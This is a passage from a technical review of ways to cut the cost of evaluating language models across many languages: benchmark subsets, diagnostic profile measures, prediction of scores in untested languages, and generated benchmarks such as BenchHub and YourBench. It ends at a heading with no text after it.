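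Accuracy on the selected halves was also a poor estimate of the full score. With the one-parameter IRT model, a new language model's accuracy on the selected MGSM questions differed from its full score by 8.6 points on average, whereas a random half would typically be off by about 2.3 points at 70% accuracy. With the three-parameter model, accuracy on the selected Global-MMLU questions was 18 points above the full score on average. A tester would have to convert the answers into a score with the IRT formulas instead of reporting plain accuracy.

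All of these results come from mild compression. Half of one Global-MMLU subject area is about 33 questions, and each check ranked only about 20 new models. Lite benchmarks often keep 5% of the questions or fewer, and Dhar and colleagues didn't test selecting questions in one language and using them in another at that size. They also didn't test frontier models or questions originally written in a language other than English, and four of the seven Global-MMLU languages were European.

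### Translated tests and native tests

Even a subset that perfectly reproduces a translated benchmark's results is only as useful as the benchmark. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined whether translated tests rank models as native ones do. They ran 29 models, from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, on machine-translated MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

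Strong models do well on most tests, so some agreement is inevitable. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's native score from its size and its result on a reading test in the same language. They then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction:

| Native test | Kendall correlation with translated MMLU | Shared models in the top five | Does translated MMLU improve the prediction? |
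|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | Yes |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 | Uncertain |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | Uncertain |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 | No clear evidence |

Translated MMLU was a good substitute for exams on similar school and professional subjects. On the test of facts about Swedish people and events, it put about one in four pairs of models in the wrong order. The Swedish test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may be partly responsible. Translated MMLU still agreed well with the Norwegian quiz, which has plenty of local content, so local content alone doesn't make a translated test useless.

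The agreement would probably be lower among models of similar size, which are harder to rank on any test. A Swedish museum choosing between 8-billion-parameter models for a visitor guide should write its own questions about Sweden, even if a precise MMLU subset is available.

Comparing languages still takes translated tests, however, because localised benchmarks aren't matched in difficulty, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out.

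### Building a short test for several languages

A random sample is the safest starting point because it doesn't require questions to behave the same way after translation. A tester who selects questions based on models' answers in English should use the one-parameter model, or simply the share of models that got each question right, because discrimination estimated in English is of little use in other languages.

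The tester should also screen the translations, preferably before choosing the subset, so that the short test is designed to reproduce the corrected benchmark. A practical way is to run a few strong models and look for questions that most of them answer correctly in English but wrongly in the other language. In the earlier price example, five runs of MMLU-ProX-Lite in all 29 languages would cost about $3,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate. With answers from more models, a DIF test can find smaller shifts in difficulty, and *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) builds such shifts into the IRT model.

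Someone who speaks the language should check a flagged question before it is deleted. If a Swahili question, for example, is worded correctly and naturally but models still fail it, the failure reflects a real weakness in the models. Deleting every such question would make the models look equally good in all languages.

Finally, the short test needs a separate check in each language and, where there are enough questions, in each subject. The average correlation over seven languages can be high even when the short test fails in Swahili. With small models, the compute needed for this check is manageable. Dhar and colleagues used about 280 GPU hours to run all their models on both benchmarks, slightly less than Xuan and colleagues needed to run one model on the full MMLU-ProX.

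## Whether a short test still shows where a model is weak

Developers often run a benchmark to decide what to fix. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, noticed that it was weak in mathematics, so they used a separate set of mathematics problems to guide their choice of further training data. They could only do this because they had scores for separate abilities. A short test can lose this information even when it ranks models correctly, as in this made-up example:

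| Model | History (50 items) | Science (40) | Law (10) | Full score | Short test: 10 history, 10 science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The short test ranks the models correctly, with an average error under 2 points. But it has no law questions, so it can't show that the best model overall is by far the worst at law. Adding a single law question would hardly help, because each model's law score would then be either 0% or 100%.

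Real models are also stronger in some areas than in others. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The GaoYao Benchmark*, ranked 23 models on general multilingual tasks and on knowledge specific to a single culture. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked 15th on the general tasks and 4th on the cultural ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 1st on the general tasks and 8th on the cultural ones.

### Two measures of diagnostic fidelity

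*Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to measure how well a short test preserves a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. Both start by sorting the items into groups and calculating one model's score in each group, first on the full benchmark and then from the short test.

- *Profile alignment* is Spearman's correlation between the two sets of group scores. It is 1 if the short test puts the model's groups in the right order from strongest to weakest.
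- *Weakness recall* is the share of the model's three lowest-scoring groups that the short test also places in the bottom three. If the true bottom three are law, medicine and geography, and the short test gives law, medicine and chemistry, the recall is 67%.

Vivek and colleagues had already used anchor items to map where a model does well or badly. The new measures check such a map against groups the tester chose in advance.

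Like ranking fidelity, both measures depend only on order. If a model's third- and fourth-weakest groups score 61.0% and 61.2%, swapping them lowers recall by a third, even though a 0.2-point difference would hardly matter to a developer.

### Dividing the questions among groups

The obvious way to avoid missing law is to draw questions from each group separately, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. The tester then has to decide how many questions each group gets. National surveys that also report regional figures raise the same problem, and *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* lists the usual rules. *Equal allocation* gives every group the same number, and *proportional allocation* follows group size. *Power allocation* is a compromise. In the simplified form that Liu and colleagues use, a group of *N* items has the weight

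`N^β`

With β = 0 this is equal allocation, and with β = 1 it is proportional. Suppose three groups have 900, 100 and 25 items, and the tester can ask 48 questions. If each group first gets one question and the rule divides the other 45, the results are:

| Rule | 900 items | 100 items | 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (β = 0) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Power (β = 0.5) | 31 | 11 | 6 |
| Proportional (β = 1) | 41 | 5 | 2 |

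The best rule for estimating the overall score is *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group questions in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. With right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 in a group where the model scores 50% and 0.3 where it scores 90%, so the harder group gets 1.67 times as many questions as an easier one of the same size.

The tester doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese models, estimates them by first asking 5% of the questions in each group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by how much a smaller model's ten attempts at each one varied, then estimates the standard deviations from that model's answers. With 70 questions, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with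 random sampling, or the typical error by up to about 15%. That is a modest gain for the overall score, and the stronger reason to stratify is to get usable scores for small groups.

### The comparison on eight multilingual benchmarks

In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu and colleagues compared selection methods on eight benchmarks, including INCLUDE, MGSM, a translated MMLU and a reading test. The benchmarks have between 571 and 39,105 items in 2 to 21 languages. An automatic tagger called M-Tag sorted the items into up to 35 capability groups, each combining items from all languages.

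Each benchmark had answers from 40 to 42 model configurations. About 70% of these served as source models and the rest as targets, and the team averaged the results over three such splits. Every method could ask the target 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. Each cell in the table gives the results at those three budgets, in that order:

| Method | Weakest groups found | Profile alignment | Ranking correlation | Score error in points |
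|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 / 36 / 41% | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 4.6 / 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Random within groups | 30 / 46 / 57% | 0.29 / 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.88 / 0.93 | 7.2 / 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Anchor Points | 61 / 62 / 63% | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 3.1 / 2.2 / 1.9 |
| TailoredBench | 59 / 62 / 63% | 0.70 / 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.93 / 0.94 | 3.1 / 2.2 / 1.7 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 58 / 62 / 63% | 0.64 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.96 | 3.4 / 2.0 / 1.3 |
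| DiagAnchor | 60 / 66 / 72% | 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 3.1 / 2.0 / 1.7 |

With 10% of the items, a plain random sample ranks the models almost as well as any other method but finds only 41% of their weakest groups. *tinyBenchmarks* ranks the models best but misses about a third of the weak groups. DiagAnchor, the team's own method, finds 72% of them, and its ranking correlation is slightly below the best. With 5% of the items, it finds more weak groups than any other method with 10%.

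Picking three groups at random would find about 11% of the weakest ones, so all the methods do better than chance. But Anchor Points barely improves with ten times as many questions, going from 61% to 63%. This is probably because most models are weak in the same groups, the ones with the hardest questions. The source models' answers already show which groups these are, and the target's own answers add little. The comparison has no baseline that uses the source models' average profile without testing the target, so it's unclear how much of the 61% comes from diagnosing the individual model. DiagAnchor's rise from 60% to 72% is better evidence that a method is using the target's answers.

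The profile column covers only groups that every method could score, which leaves out groups that the random samples missed. With all groups included, the profile alignment at 10% is 0.90 for DiagAnchor, 0.78 for random sampling within groups and 0.71 for *tinyBenchmarks*. A tester with no source models can therefore get a fairly good profile just by sampling from every group, if the sample is large enough.

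### How DiagAnchor works

DiagAnchor combines stratified sampling with predictions from source models:

1. Give every group one question if the budget allows, and divide the rest by power allocation with β = 0.5.
2. Within each group, cluster the items by the source models' answers, and choose the item nearest the centre of each cluster as an anchor item.
3. Ask the target all the anchor items.
4. Give each source model a weight proportional to `e^(−d/0.1)`, where *d* is its average squared difference from the target on the anchors. If one source model disagrees with the target on 10% of the anchors and another on 30%, their weights are 88% and 12%.
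5. Predict the target's score on every item as the weighted average of the source models' scores.
6. Match each untested item to the anchor with the most similar answers from the source models, and correct its prediction by the error on that anchor.
7. Average the results within each group to get the profile, and over all items to get the overall score.

Suppose the weighted source models average 0.60 on an anchor and 0.45 on an untested item matched to it. If the target gets the anchor right, it scores 0.40 above the prediction, so the estimate for the untested item rises from 0.45 to 0.85. If the target gets the anchor wrong, the estimate falls to −0.15, which the method replaces with 0.

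Unlike TailoredBench, DiagAnchor can give every target model the same questions, so the tester can still compare two models' answers question by question. The budgets in the comparison don't include the source models' full runs.

### Where the improvement comes from

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Choosing anchors within groups instead of across the whole benchmark, with the same correction step, lowered weakness recall by 1.4 points at the 1% budget but raised it by 2.2 points at 5% and 6.0 points at 10%. Using the source models' predictions and the correction instead of a weighted average of the observed answers, with the same anchors, raised recall from 39% to 60% at the 1% budget but only from 67% to 72% at 10%. So the predictions matter most when the target model answers few questions, and the choice of questions matters more as the budget grows.

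Changing β showed what it costs to favour small groups. These are the results at the 5% budget:

| β | Weakest groups found | Profile alignment, all groups | Ranking correlation | Score error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal) | 70% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 (default) | 66% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| 1 (proportional) | 62% | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.9 |

Equal allocation was best for finding weak areas at every budget, and at 5% its score error was only 0.3 points higher than that of proportional allocation. A β below the default is therefore probably better for a developer looking for weak areas.

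The team also tested DiagAnchor on newer models, using the ten most recent as targets and 25 to 27 earlier ones as sources. It still led the best other method in weakness recall by 1.8 points at the 5% budget (down from 3.9) and by 4.8 points at 10% (down from 9.0). At 1% it was behind, as in the main experiment. Using half as many source models reduced recall by at most 2.6 points but increased the score error by 20–26%.

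Liu and colleagues didn't run significance tests, but DiagAnchor's 9-point lead at 10% is unlikely to be due to chance, because it had the highest recall on all eight benchmarks at that budget. The lead amounts to one more correctly identified weak group for about every four models. DiagAnchor led on only four benchmarks at 5% and one at 1%, which gives little reason to prefer it for very short tests. The same percentage can also mean very different test lengths, since 10% is 57 items on the smallest benchmark and 3,911 on the largest.

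### Whether the weak groups are real

The measures treat the full benchmark's group scores as correct, but those scores depend on the tagger, M-Tag. It agreed with a human annotator on 87.5% of 2,728 examples similar to its training data and on 80% of 50 other examples, where the small sample gives a margin of error of 11 points. Only one person labelled each example, so we don't know how often two people would agree.

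Wrong labels affect small groups most. If the tagger moves 1% of a 900-item group into a 25-item group, it adds nine items, and about a quarter of the items in the small group then don't belong there.

The groups also probably don't all represent separate abilities. MGSM contains only arithmetic problems, yet M-Tag spread them over 27 groups. The labels probably reflect the story in a problem as well as the skill needed to solve it, so a developer may not be able to tell from a low score in one of these groups what training data to add.

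Many of the groups are small, too. MGSM's 250 problems come to about nine per group, or roughly 100 items across 11 languages. If answers to translations of the same problem correlate at 0.28, as in Miller's results, those 100 items are only as informative as about 27 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is then 15 points. Some of the three "weakest" groups may therefore rank among the weakest by chance, and a short test that includes most of a small group's questions will reproduce that chance result.

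Yauney and colleagues chose a subset of questions for each subject and found that these subsets were slightly worse at comparing models on new questions from the same subject than on the questions they were chosen from. A developer should check a suspected weakness with new questions before spending money on training data to fix it.

### Finding weak languages

A group that combines all languages can hide a weakness in one of them. If a model is good at medicine in 17 languages and poor in Swahili, its medicine score will still look fine. The INCLUDE items in this comparison cover 35 groups and 18 languages, or 630 combinations averaging 14 items each. A 10% test has on average fewer than two questions per combination, far too few to show whether a model is weak at medicine in Swahili.

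In an appendix, Liu and colleagues grouped the same predictions by language instead, leaving out the one benchmark with only two languages. At the 10% budget, DiagAnchor found 64% of each model's three weakest languages, compared with 63% for TailoredBench and Anchor Points and 52% for random sampling. DiagAnchor also led slightly at 5%, but not at 1%. These leads are too small to show that it is better at finding weak languages. Random sampling within capability groups found only 49% at 10%, less than plain random sampling, so a test balanced by subject isn't necessarily balanced by language.

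A short test is most likely to miss a weakness in a language with few items. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, including 3,600 in English and 100 in Yoruba. A 1% random sample contains one Yoruba item on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A 5% sample contains about five, so the Yoruba score can only move in steps of about 20 points. Power allocation by language with β = 0.5 would give English about 6 times as many questions as Yoruba instead of 36 times. Fully parallel benchmarks such as MMLU-ProX have the same number of items in every language, but a very short test still has few questions in each.

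Source models can be used to predict scores in languages with few test questions, but the predictions may miss weaknesses that a developer needs to know about. DiagAnchor uses one set of source-model weights for all languages, so the languages with the most anchors largely determine those weights. It can also match a Yoruba item to an English anchor. If further training damaged a model's Yoruba but left its English unchanged, a test with almost no Yoruba questions would still predict a normal Yoruba score.

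Saving money on the overall score can make a model's weaknesses even harder to see. *ReLE* divides each group's allocation by the square root of its cost per item. If a tester applied that rule to languages, a language whose answers use four times as many tokens would get half as many questions, other things being equal. Models are often weakest in the languages that need the most tokens.

The simplest protection is to set a minimum number of questions for each language before dividing the rest of the budget. Ling and colleagues recommend directly testing any part of the benchmark where a method's estimates aren't reliable. In the example, asking all 100 Yoruba questions would use only 1% of the full benchmark's items. Even then, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points as a measure of the model's ability in Yoruba, so the short test should keep all 100.

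## Predicting results in languages that were not tested

Asking a model 100 Yoruba questions costs little once someone has written or translated them. Nobody has done this for most of the world's languages, so a tester who wants a score in one of them has to predict it from results in other languages. Prediction could also offer the largest saving on existing benchmarks, since skipping a language removes the entire cost of testing it.

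### Why a missing score can be predicted

In this made-up table, model D has never taken the Swahili test:

| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| C | 50% | 38% | 18% |
| D | 82% | 73% | ? |

Every model's log-odds are 0.5 lower in Hindi than in English, and 1.5 lower in Swahili than in English. Model D scores 82% in English, which is log-odds of 1.5, so its predicted log-odds in Swahili are 0, or 50%. The whole table can be reproduced from six numbers: an ability for each of the four models and a shift for each of the two languages other than English.

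Real models are less regular. If D's developer used hardly any Swahili text in training, the true score might be 25%. Other models with the same gap would help predict this, because a second pattern could record how much each model lacks training in African languages and how much that matters in each test.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used this approach to complete a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the cells had published scores. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds, puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing cell as

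`overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂`

Each *u* describes the model and each *v* describes the benchmark. Using two such products gave the smallest errors on hidden scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. The predictions put 84% of all model pairs in the right order, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart.

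They also predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is too low because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 published scores, ten of the 25 errors are automatically zero.

Each column of this table is a benchmark rather than a language, so MGSM has a single column for all its languages. The results show that benchmark scores overlap a great deal, but they don't show how well anyone can predict a model's performance in Swahili.

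### Multilingual-IRT: predicting individual answers

Lior, Frostig and colleagues work with single answers instead of scores. Their method, Multilingual-IRT, which they present in *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, adds three kinds of parameters to item response theory:

- *Difficulty deviations* let a question be harder or easier in one language than it is in general.
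- *Split discriminability* separates how much an answer depends on knowing the content from how much it depends on the language.
- *Ability residuals* let a model be better or worse in one language than its general ability suggests.

A simple formula can illustrate how such parts fit together, though it isn't the paper's own equation:

`log-odds = a_content × (θ − b) + a_language × (r − d)`

Here θ is the model's general ability, *b* is the question's general difficulty, *r* is the model's residual in the language, and *d* is the question's extra difficulty in that language. If a language is hard for every model, *r* is low for all of them, and the average of *r* across models gives the language's overall shift.

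Suppose θ is 1, *b* is 0 and `a_content` is 1, and *r* and *d* are both 0 in English. The model then has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If *r* is −0.6 and *d* is 0.4 in Swahili, the chance falls to 50% when `a_language` is 1. A question that consists mostly of equations might have an `a_language` of 0.5, which gives a 62% chance in Swahili. A long legal question might have an `a_language` of 2, which gives a 27% chance.

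Lior and colleagues fitted Multilingual-IRT to the answers of 25 models in the 29 languages of MMLU-ProX and predicted answers that were left out of the fitting. They measured the error with *binary cross-entropy*, which is −ln(*p*) for each answer, where *p* is the probability the method gave to the outcome that occurred. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds far more to the error than a cautious wrong one. The error was 11–16% lower than that of the strongest accuracy-based baseline.

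A forecaster who is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.50. Cutting that by 11–16% is like becoming 84–85% sure and being right that often. This gain is useful, but it applies to individual missing answers. If one Swahili answer is missing, the same model's other Swahili answers and other models' answers to that question can help predict it. When all Swahili answers are missing, the data contain nothing about *r* or *d* in Swahili, so the formula can use only the model's general ability and the question's general difficulty.

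The same parameters can help find bad translations. A search for questions with low accuracy will mostly return questions in the languages where models are weakest. Once the formula accounts for each language's overall difficulty, a single faulty German question can stand out too. Multilingual-IRT's candidate errors came from all 28 non-English languages, while those of the accuracy-based baselines came mostly from a few. It also found culture-specific questions that the baselines missed. In the illustrative formula, a question about a country's customs could have a negative *d* in that country's language.

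A wide spread of candidates doesn't prove that they are real errors. Twenty-five models are also few for this purpose, given Jiang and colleagues' concerns about sample size. If the program estimated each question's shift separately, the standard error would be at least 0.57 units. That is twice as large as it would be with roughly 100 models, the number Dhar and colleagues used to show that question difficulty shifts between languages.

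### A language with no results at all

To predict results in a language that no model has been tested in, a formula needs information about the language itself. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They took 100 templates for grade-school arithmetic problems, had native speakers translate and check them in 15 languages, and generated 20 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They then ran open-weight models in 46 configurations.

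Their formula predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the model's size, whether reasoning is on, the number of web pages in the language, and the language's structural distance from English. It also has separate terms for the model, its family, the template, the language, and the combination of model and language. For an untested language, they set the last two terms to zero.

The number of web pages in a language matters more than any other feature of the language. If a model of average size with reasoning off has a 70% chance of answering correctly in one language, its chance drops to 52% in a language with about a seventh as many pages. For a model 3.6 times as large, the chance drops from 70% to only 58%.

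Enevoldsen and colleagues left out each language in turn and predicted it from the others. They also tried adding results from a few templates in the missing language. The table gives average errors in percentage points:

| Templates tested in the language | Error for one model | Error for the average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
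| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Assuming that a model does as well in the new language as it does on average in the others would give an error of about 9.8 points, so the formula clearly helps. Testing just one or two templates made the prediction worse, probably because a template can be unusually hard in one language. The main formula doesn't account for this, so it treats difficulty with one template as a weakness in the language.

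The prediction is still no more accurate than testing the language directly with 20 questions. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, a score based on 20 original questions, one per template, has a standard error of 7.5 points. That corresponds to an average error of 6.0 points, the same as the prediction's. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 20 answers of 1,000 tokens cost 80 cents, so skipping a language saves very little unless the questions would still have to be translated and the translations checked.

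Machine translation alone doesn't solve this. In Icelandic, average scores on unchecked machine translations differed by more than a point from scores on versions that native speakers had corrected. But one Icelandic speaker could probably check 20 questions in an afternoon, and those questions would reveal problems that no formula could predict.

### Predictions from published papers

Results are often scattered across papers that used different prompts and scoring rules, rather than collected in one table. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches such papers. Given a question such as how well a model would translate into Nepali, the system divides it into hypotheses and assigns each to a group of AI agents. The agents look up results, compare languages using a database of grammatical features and sometimes write a program to fit a regression.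 The system then combines their findings into a prediction.

Mittal and colleagues tested it on 1,500 questions about six tasks. They removed some papers from the system's library and used the full library to check its answers. Half of the questions asked for a score, which they converted to a scale of 0 to 100, and half asked which model or language did best:

| Evidence left in the library | Average error in points | Best option correctly named |
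|---|---|---|
| Same language, same model family | 9.4 | 29% |
| Same language, other families | 10.3 | 15% |
| Similar language, same family | 9.0 | 33% |
| Distant language, same family | 11.7 | 14% |
| Other languages, other families | 11.9 | 17% |

The system's overall error was 10.4 points, compared with 16.5 for GPT-4.1 answering directly from the same evidence. Its error ranged from 5.1 points for summarisation to 20.0 for mathematical reasoning. Even with results for the right language and model family, it was off by over 9 points, perhaps partly because a family contains models of very different strength.

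All five baselines were built on language models. The comparison had no simple baseline, such as the average published score for each task, so it's hard to tell how much the elaborate system adds. The system picked the best option only 22% of the time, so it is a poor tool for choosing a model.

### A cheap task in place of a large benchmark

A tester can run a smaller task in the language instead of predicting from old results. In *Multilingual Definition Modeling*, Marrese-Taylor, Shimomoto and colleagues (2025) asked models to define words and compared the definitions with a dictionary's using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The task used about 0.5% as many tokens as MMLU. For each of three models, they checked whether the languages with better definitions also had higher scores on translated versions of MMLU and two other benchmarks. The average correlations were 0.94,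 0.95 and 0.87.

These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. They cover only five languages: English, German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2's definitions had a BERTScore of 0.85 in English and between 0.64 and 0.68 in the other four. One language that far ahead on both tests can produce a high correlation by itself.

Among the other four languages, BERTScore did not match human judgment. Llama 2's Portuguese definitions had a slightly higher BERTScore than its French ones, but native speakers gave the Portuguese ones 1.8 out of 5 and the French ones 2.7. The quality of the Portuguese dictionary may partly explain this, since its own definitions scored only 3.0. Marrese-Taylor and colleagues acknowledge there is no evidence the results extend to other languages. Many of the languages that most need a cheap test also lack a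 good dictionary.

### Rarely tested languages and unusual models

The main objection to all these methods is that they work worst for the languages where a measurement would be most useful. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, found that 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark. Low-resource languages, those with little digital text, have tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource languages. A method that fills gaps from neighbouring results therefore has few results to use for low-resource languages.

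Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the same problem when predicting benchmark scores. Errors were larger when few models had been tested on the benchmark, when the model had few known scores, or when the table contained no similar model. Scores were also harder to predict for weaker models, and the typical error varied about fortyfold between models.

Low scores in low-resource languages are often easy to predict, because the amount of text in a language explains much of the difference in scores. The features in Enevoldsen and colleagues' formula account for 92% of the variation between languages. But they account for only 23% of the variation in how particular models do in particular languages, which is what a group choosing a model needs to know. Several large models did far worse in Estonian than predicted. The formula can also be far off in high-resource languages. It predicted that Apertus-70B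 would score 75% in English, but the model scored 23%.

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) also found that the amount of digital material best predicted accuracy. It tested what models know about languages, not how well they perform in those languages, and predicted whether accuracy for each language would be high, medium or low. If the three groups were equally large, its results imply that roughly 72% of predictions were correct for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 33% for guessing.

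Prediction errors can only be measured in languages that already have tests, so the published errors come from those languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues included Icelandic, Estonian and Marathi, but no sub-Saharan African language. Their 6-point error may not hold for Wolof, or for subjects other than arithmetic. Predicting local knowledge from general tests is especially risky. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that a model's disadvantage in a local language can shrink or reverse on questions about local culture.

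### When to predict and when to test

If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 6 points means that about 95% of predictions fall within 15 points of the actual score. The miss on Apertus-70B shows that some errors are much larger. Suppose a charity needs a model that scores at least 70% in Marathi. It can reasonably drop a candidate with a predicted score of 40%, but it should test one with a predicted score of 75%. It can't use the predictions to choose between candidates at 78% and 74%.

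Predictions can also help decide where to spend a testing budget. BenchPress estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. Similar estimates for languages would often lead evaluators to test the rare ones directly.

A prediction is not enough to establish that a model works in a language, because it is based on how similar models performed rather than on a test of the model itself. Mittal and colleagues say that their system should help plan evaluations, not replace direct tests when the stakes are high. Developers who publish predicted scores should label them as predictions, or later researchers may use them as measured data.

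Predictions are useful even for languages that have been tested. If a model scores 50 points below its predicted score, as Apertus-70B did in English, the developer should check the prompt and the program that extracts answers before concluding that the model is weak.

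## Benchmarks assembled or generated on demand

The methods described so far start from an existing benchmark and try to reproduce or predict its results at lower cost, but sometimes no existing benchmark fits. For example, a museum in Seoul that needs a model to explain traditional Korean art would learn little from a shorter MMLU. *Dynamic evaluation* means creating a test on demand, either by picking suitable questions from many existing benchmarks or by having a language model write new ones from documents.

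Unlike a selection of old questions, new questions also protect against *contamination*, the presence of test questions and answers in a model's training text. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that didn't exist when its training ended.

### Recombining existing questions

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of about 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. It focuses mainly on English, with 183,000 questions, and Korean, with 137,000. BenchHub labels each source benchmark by task type, answer format and whether the model needs tools such as a calculator. It labels each question by subject, the skill it requires (knowledge, reasoning or value judgments) and whether it depends on a particular culture. A user can ask for any combination, such as Korean questions that test expert knowledge of traditional art, and draw a test from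 the matches.

BenchHub uses a small language model to label individual questions. Its labels matched reference labels 87% of the time for subject, 97% for skill and 99% for cultural content. A test on one narrow subject can therefore contain quite a few questions on other subjects. BenchHub examines how labelling errors affect its results, but only for error rates up to 1.5%, far below the 13% for subject labels.

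BenchHub's labels show that a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate which subjects it covers. They place 65% of the English questions outside the subjects that their benchmark's makers advertise, though labelling errors may inflate this figure. The mix of subjects also differs between languages. Humanities and social sciences make up more than half of the English MMLU, while 76% of KMMLU, a similar collection of Korean exam questions, is STEM. A model's scores on the two may therefore differ because of the subjects rather than the language.

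To find out how much the mixture matters, the team ran 15 open-weight models and drew 100 tests of 1,000 questions by each of four methods: plain random sampling, sampling within each subject, and two methods that copied the subject mixtures of other benchmarks. On average, a model's score varied by 3.4 points between methods in English and by 5.0 in Korean. A single random test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of 2.8 points at 70% accuracy, so the choice of mixture can affect a score as much as random sampling error does. Just over half of the comparisons between two methods also showed a statistically significant change in a model's rank, but with 100 tests per method, even a small shift in average rank can be significant.

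The team then built custom tests for five possible uses. In each case, the top five models weren't the same five as on a general test. For an English legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B for first place. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two models kept their places, but Mistral Small 3.2 entered the top five in third place. The table gives no scores or margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The museum in Seoul could use such a ranking to shortlist models, but not to choose the best one.

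### Writing questions from documents

If no suitable questions exist, a language model can write them. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source program that turns a collection of documents into a test in seven steps:

1. **Convert the documents.** The program turns PDFs, Word files and web pages into plain text, and a model that can process images describes the pictures.
2. **Split the text.** It cuts each document into passages, starting a new one when the topic changes or the passage gets too long. It also joins some separate passages so that a question can require facts from several places.
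3. **Summarise.** A model summarises the whole document, because a single passage, such as a table, may make little sense alone.
4. **Generate questions.** Several models receive the summary and a passage. They write questions and answers, and quote the exact words that support each answer.
5. **Check the quotations.** The program compares each quotation with the passage and drops the question if the average match is 85% or less.
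6. **Remove duplicates.** It groups questions with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, which then counts in proportion to the size of the group.
7. **Mark the answers.** Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key. For open questions, several judge models compare the answers of two models at a time.

The quotation check takes little compute because it only compares strings of characters. If a question has two quotations, one matching perfectly and the other by 60%, the average is 80% and the question is discarded. The check only shows that the quoted words are in the document, so a question with a perfect quotation can still have a wrong answer.

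In the last step, a judge may prefer whichever answer it reads first. Each judge therefore sees both orders and gives a score *V* between −1 and 1, where a positive score favours the first answer:

`corrected score for A = ( V(A first) − V(B first) ) / 2`

Suppose A's answer is better by 0.3, but the judge adds 0.2 to whichever answer comes first. It then scores the first answer 0.5 above the second when A is first, and 0.1 below the second when B is first. The corrected score for A is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, because the 0.2 added to the first answer cancels out.

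Twenty trained annotators checked the quality of a sample of 2,000 questions that 26 models had written from recent documents. Three annotators judged each question, which passed if a majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the document alone. About 85% of the questions passed. The rate was 96% for questions by o3-mini and 81% for those by Qwen2.5 32B.

The diversity score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how far apart the questions are in meaning with how evenly they cover topics. o3-mini scored only 0.26, while Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93. A generator that sticks to simple facts makes few mistakes but covers less of the document. However, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.90 on both validity and diversity, so a tester doesn't always have to choose between them.

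### How well a generated test replaces MMLU

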